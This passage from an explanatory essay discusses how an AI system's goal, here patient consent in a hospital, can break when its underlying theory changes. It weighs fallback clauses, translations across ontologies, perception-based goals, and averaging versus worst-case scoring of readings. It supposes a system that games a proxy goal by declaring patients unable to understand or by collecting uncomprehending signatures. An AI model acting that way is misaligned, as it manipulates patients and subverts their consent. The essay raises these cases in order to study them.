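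It seems best for the system to report what it found, for patients or their representatives to decide what the goal has to protect, and for the designers to write and test the new version. This could take months, and the hospital has to keep running in the meantime.

### Acting on an unfinished audit

The simplest protection is a fallback clause, such as "if the patient can't understand the operation, ask their next of kin". It is easy to write, but it covers only failures that somebody has foreseen, so it doesn't protect against theories that nobody has thought of. Someone also has to judge when it applies. If relatives are easier to persuade than patients, a system whose goal is to keep operating theatres full has an incentive to judge more patients unable to understand.

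Designers could prepare for many theories at once. Beyond the corridor example, de Blanc imagines a programmer who defines a family of possible ontologies and assigns values to the states of one of them. A program then translates those values into the other ontologies before anyone switches the agent on. The agent never has to improvise a translation, and the designers can inspect the translations in advance.

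The number of versions to translate grows quickly with the number of assumptions. A model of how patients decide that involves 20 yes-or-no assumptions has more than a million versions. De Blanc calls his translation method ad hoc and says that it isn't practical for large ontologies. The true theory may also lie outside the family, and preparing translations in advance doesn't ensure that they are good.

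De Blanc also considers defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, because a change of theory doesn't affect those terms. The hospital, for example, could define consent as a signature on a scanned form. But the system could then succeed by getting signatures from people who don't understand what they are signing. De Blanc rejects this approach because we care about the world, not about what the agent perceives.

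*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* proposes that an agent should assign values to statements it can think about, such as "the patient consented", rather than to complete descriptions of the physical world. The agent would then not have to work out what consent is in terms of particles. One reviewer replied that this is only a hint of a solution until someone explains what language the statements are in and how the agent revises their values. The proposal also doesn't help if a statement rests on a mistake.

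The system could instead keep several readings of its goal and look for an action that does well on all of them. Suppose it is 80% confident that consent means a signed form and 20% confident that it means real understanding. It scores two actions from 0 to 1 on each reading:

| | Signed form | Real understanding | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate now | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Explain the operation again first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

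If the system maximises the average score across readings of "consent", it operates now, although this does badly if consent means understanding. If it judges each action by its worst score, it explains the operation again. But the worst-score rule fails if one reading is impossible to satisfy, such as "a choice that nothing caused", which no human choice is. Both actions score 0 on that reading, so the rule can't rank one above the other. Someone has to remove the empty reading first, and identifying it takes an audit. The number of readings is also a problem, since two versions of each of the four commitments already give 16 combinations.

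When the readings call for different actions, the system can ask someone. If this happens with 3% of 10,000 patients a year, staff will have to answer 300 questions, which a hospital could probably manage. But staff may not have time in an emergency, and an unconscious patient can't answer. The system also has to detect that the readings conflict, which it can't do if it has learned only one of them.

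Even when the agent asks, its question may contain the original mistake. If it asks staff which of a patient's two answers expressed the real preference, they will probably choose one, although the patient may have had no preference until somebody described the operation.
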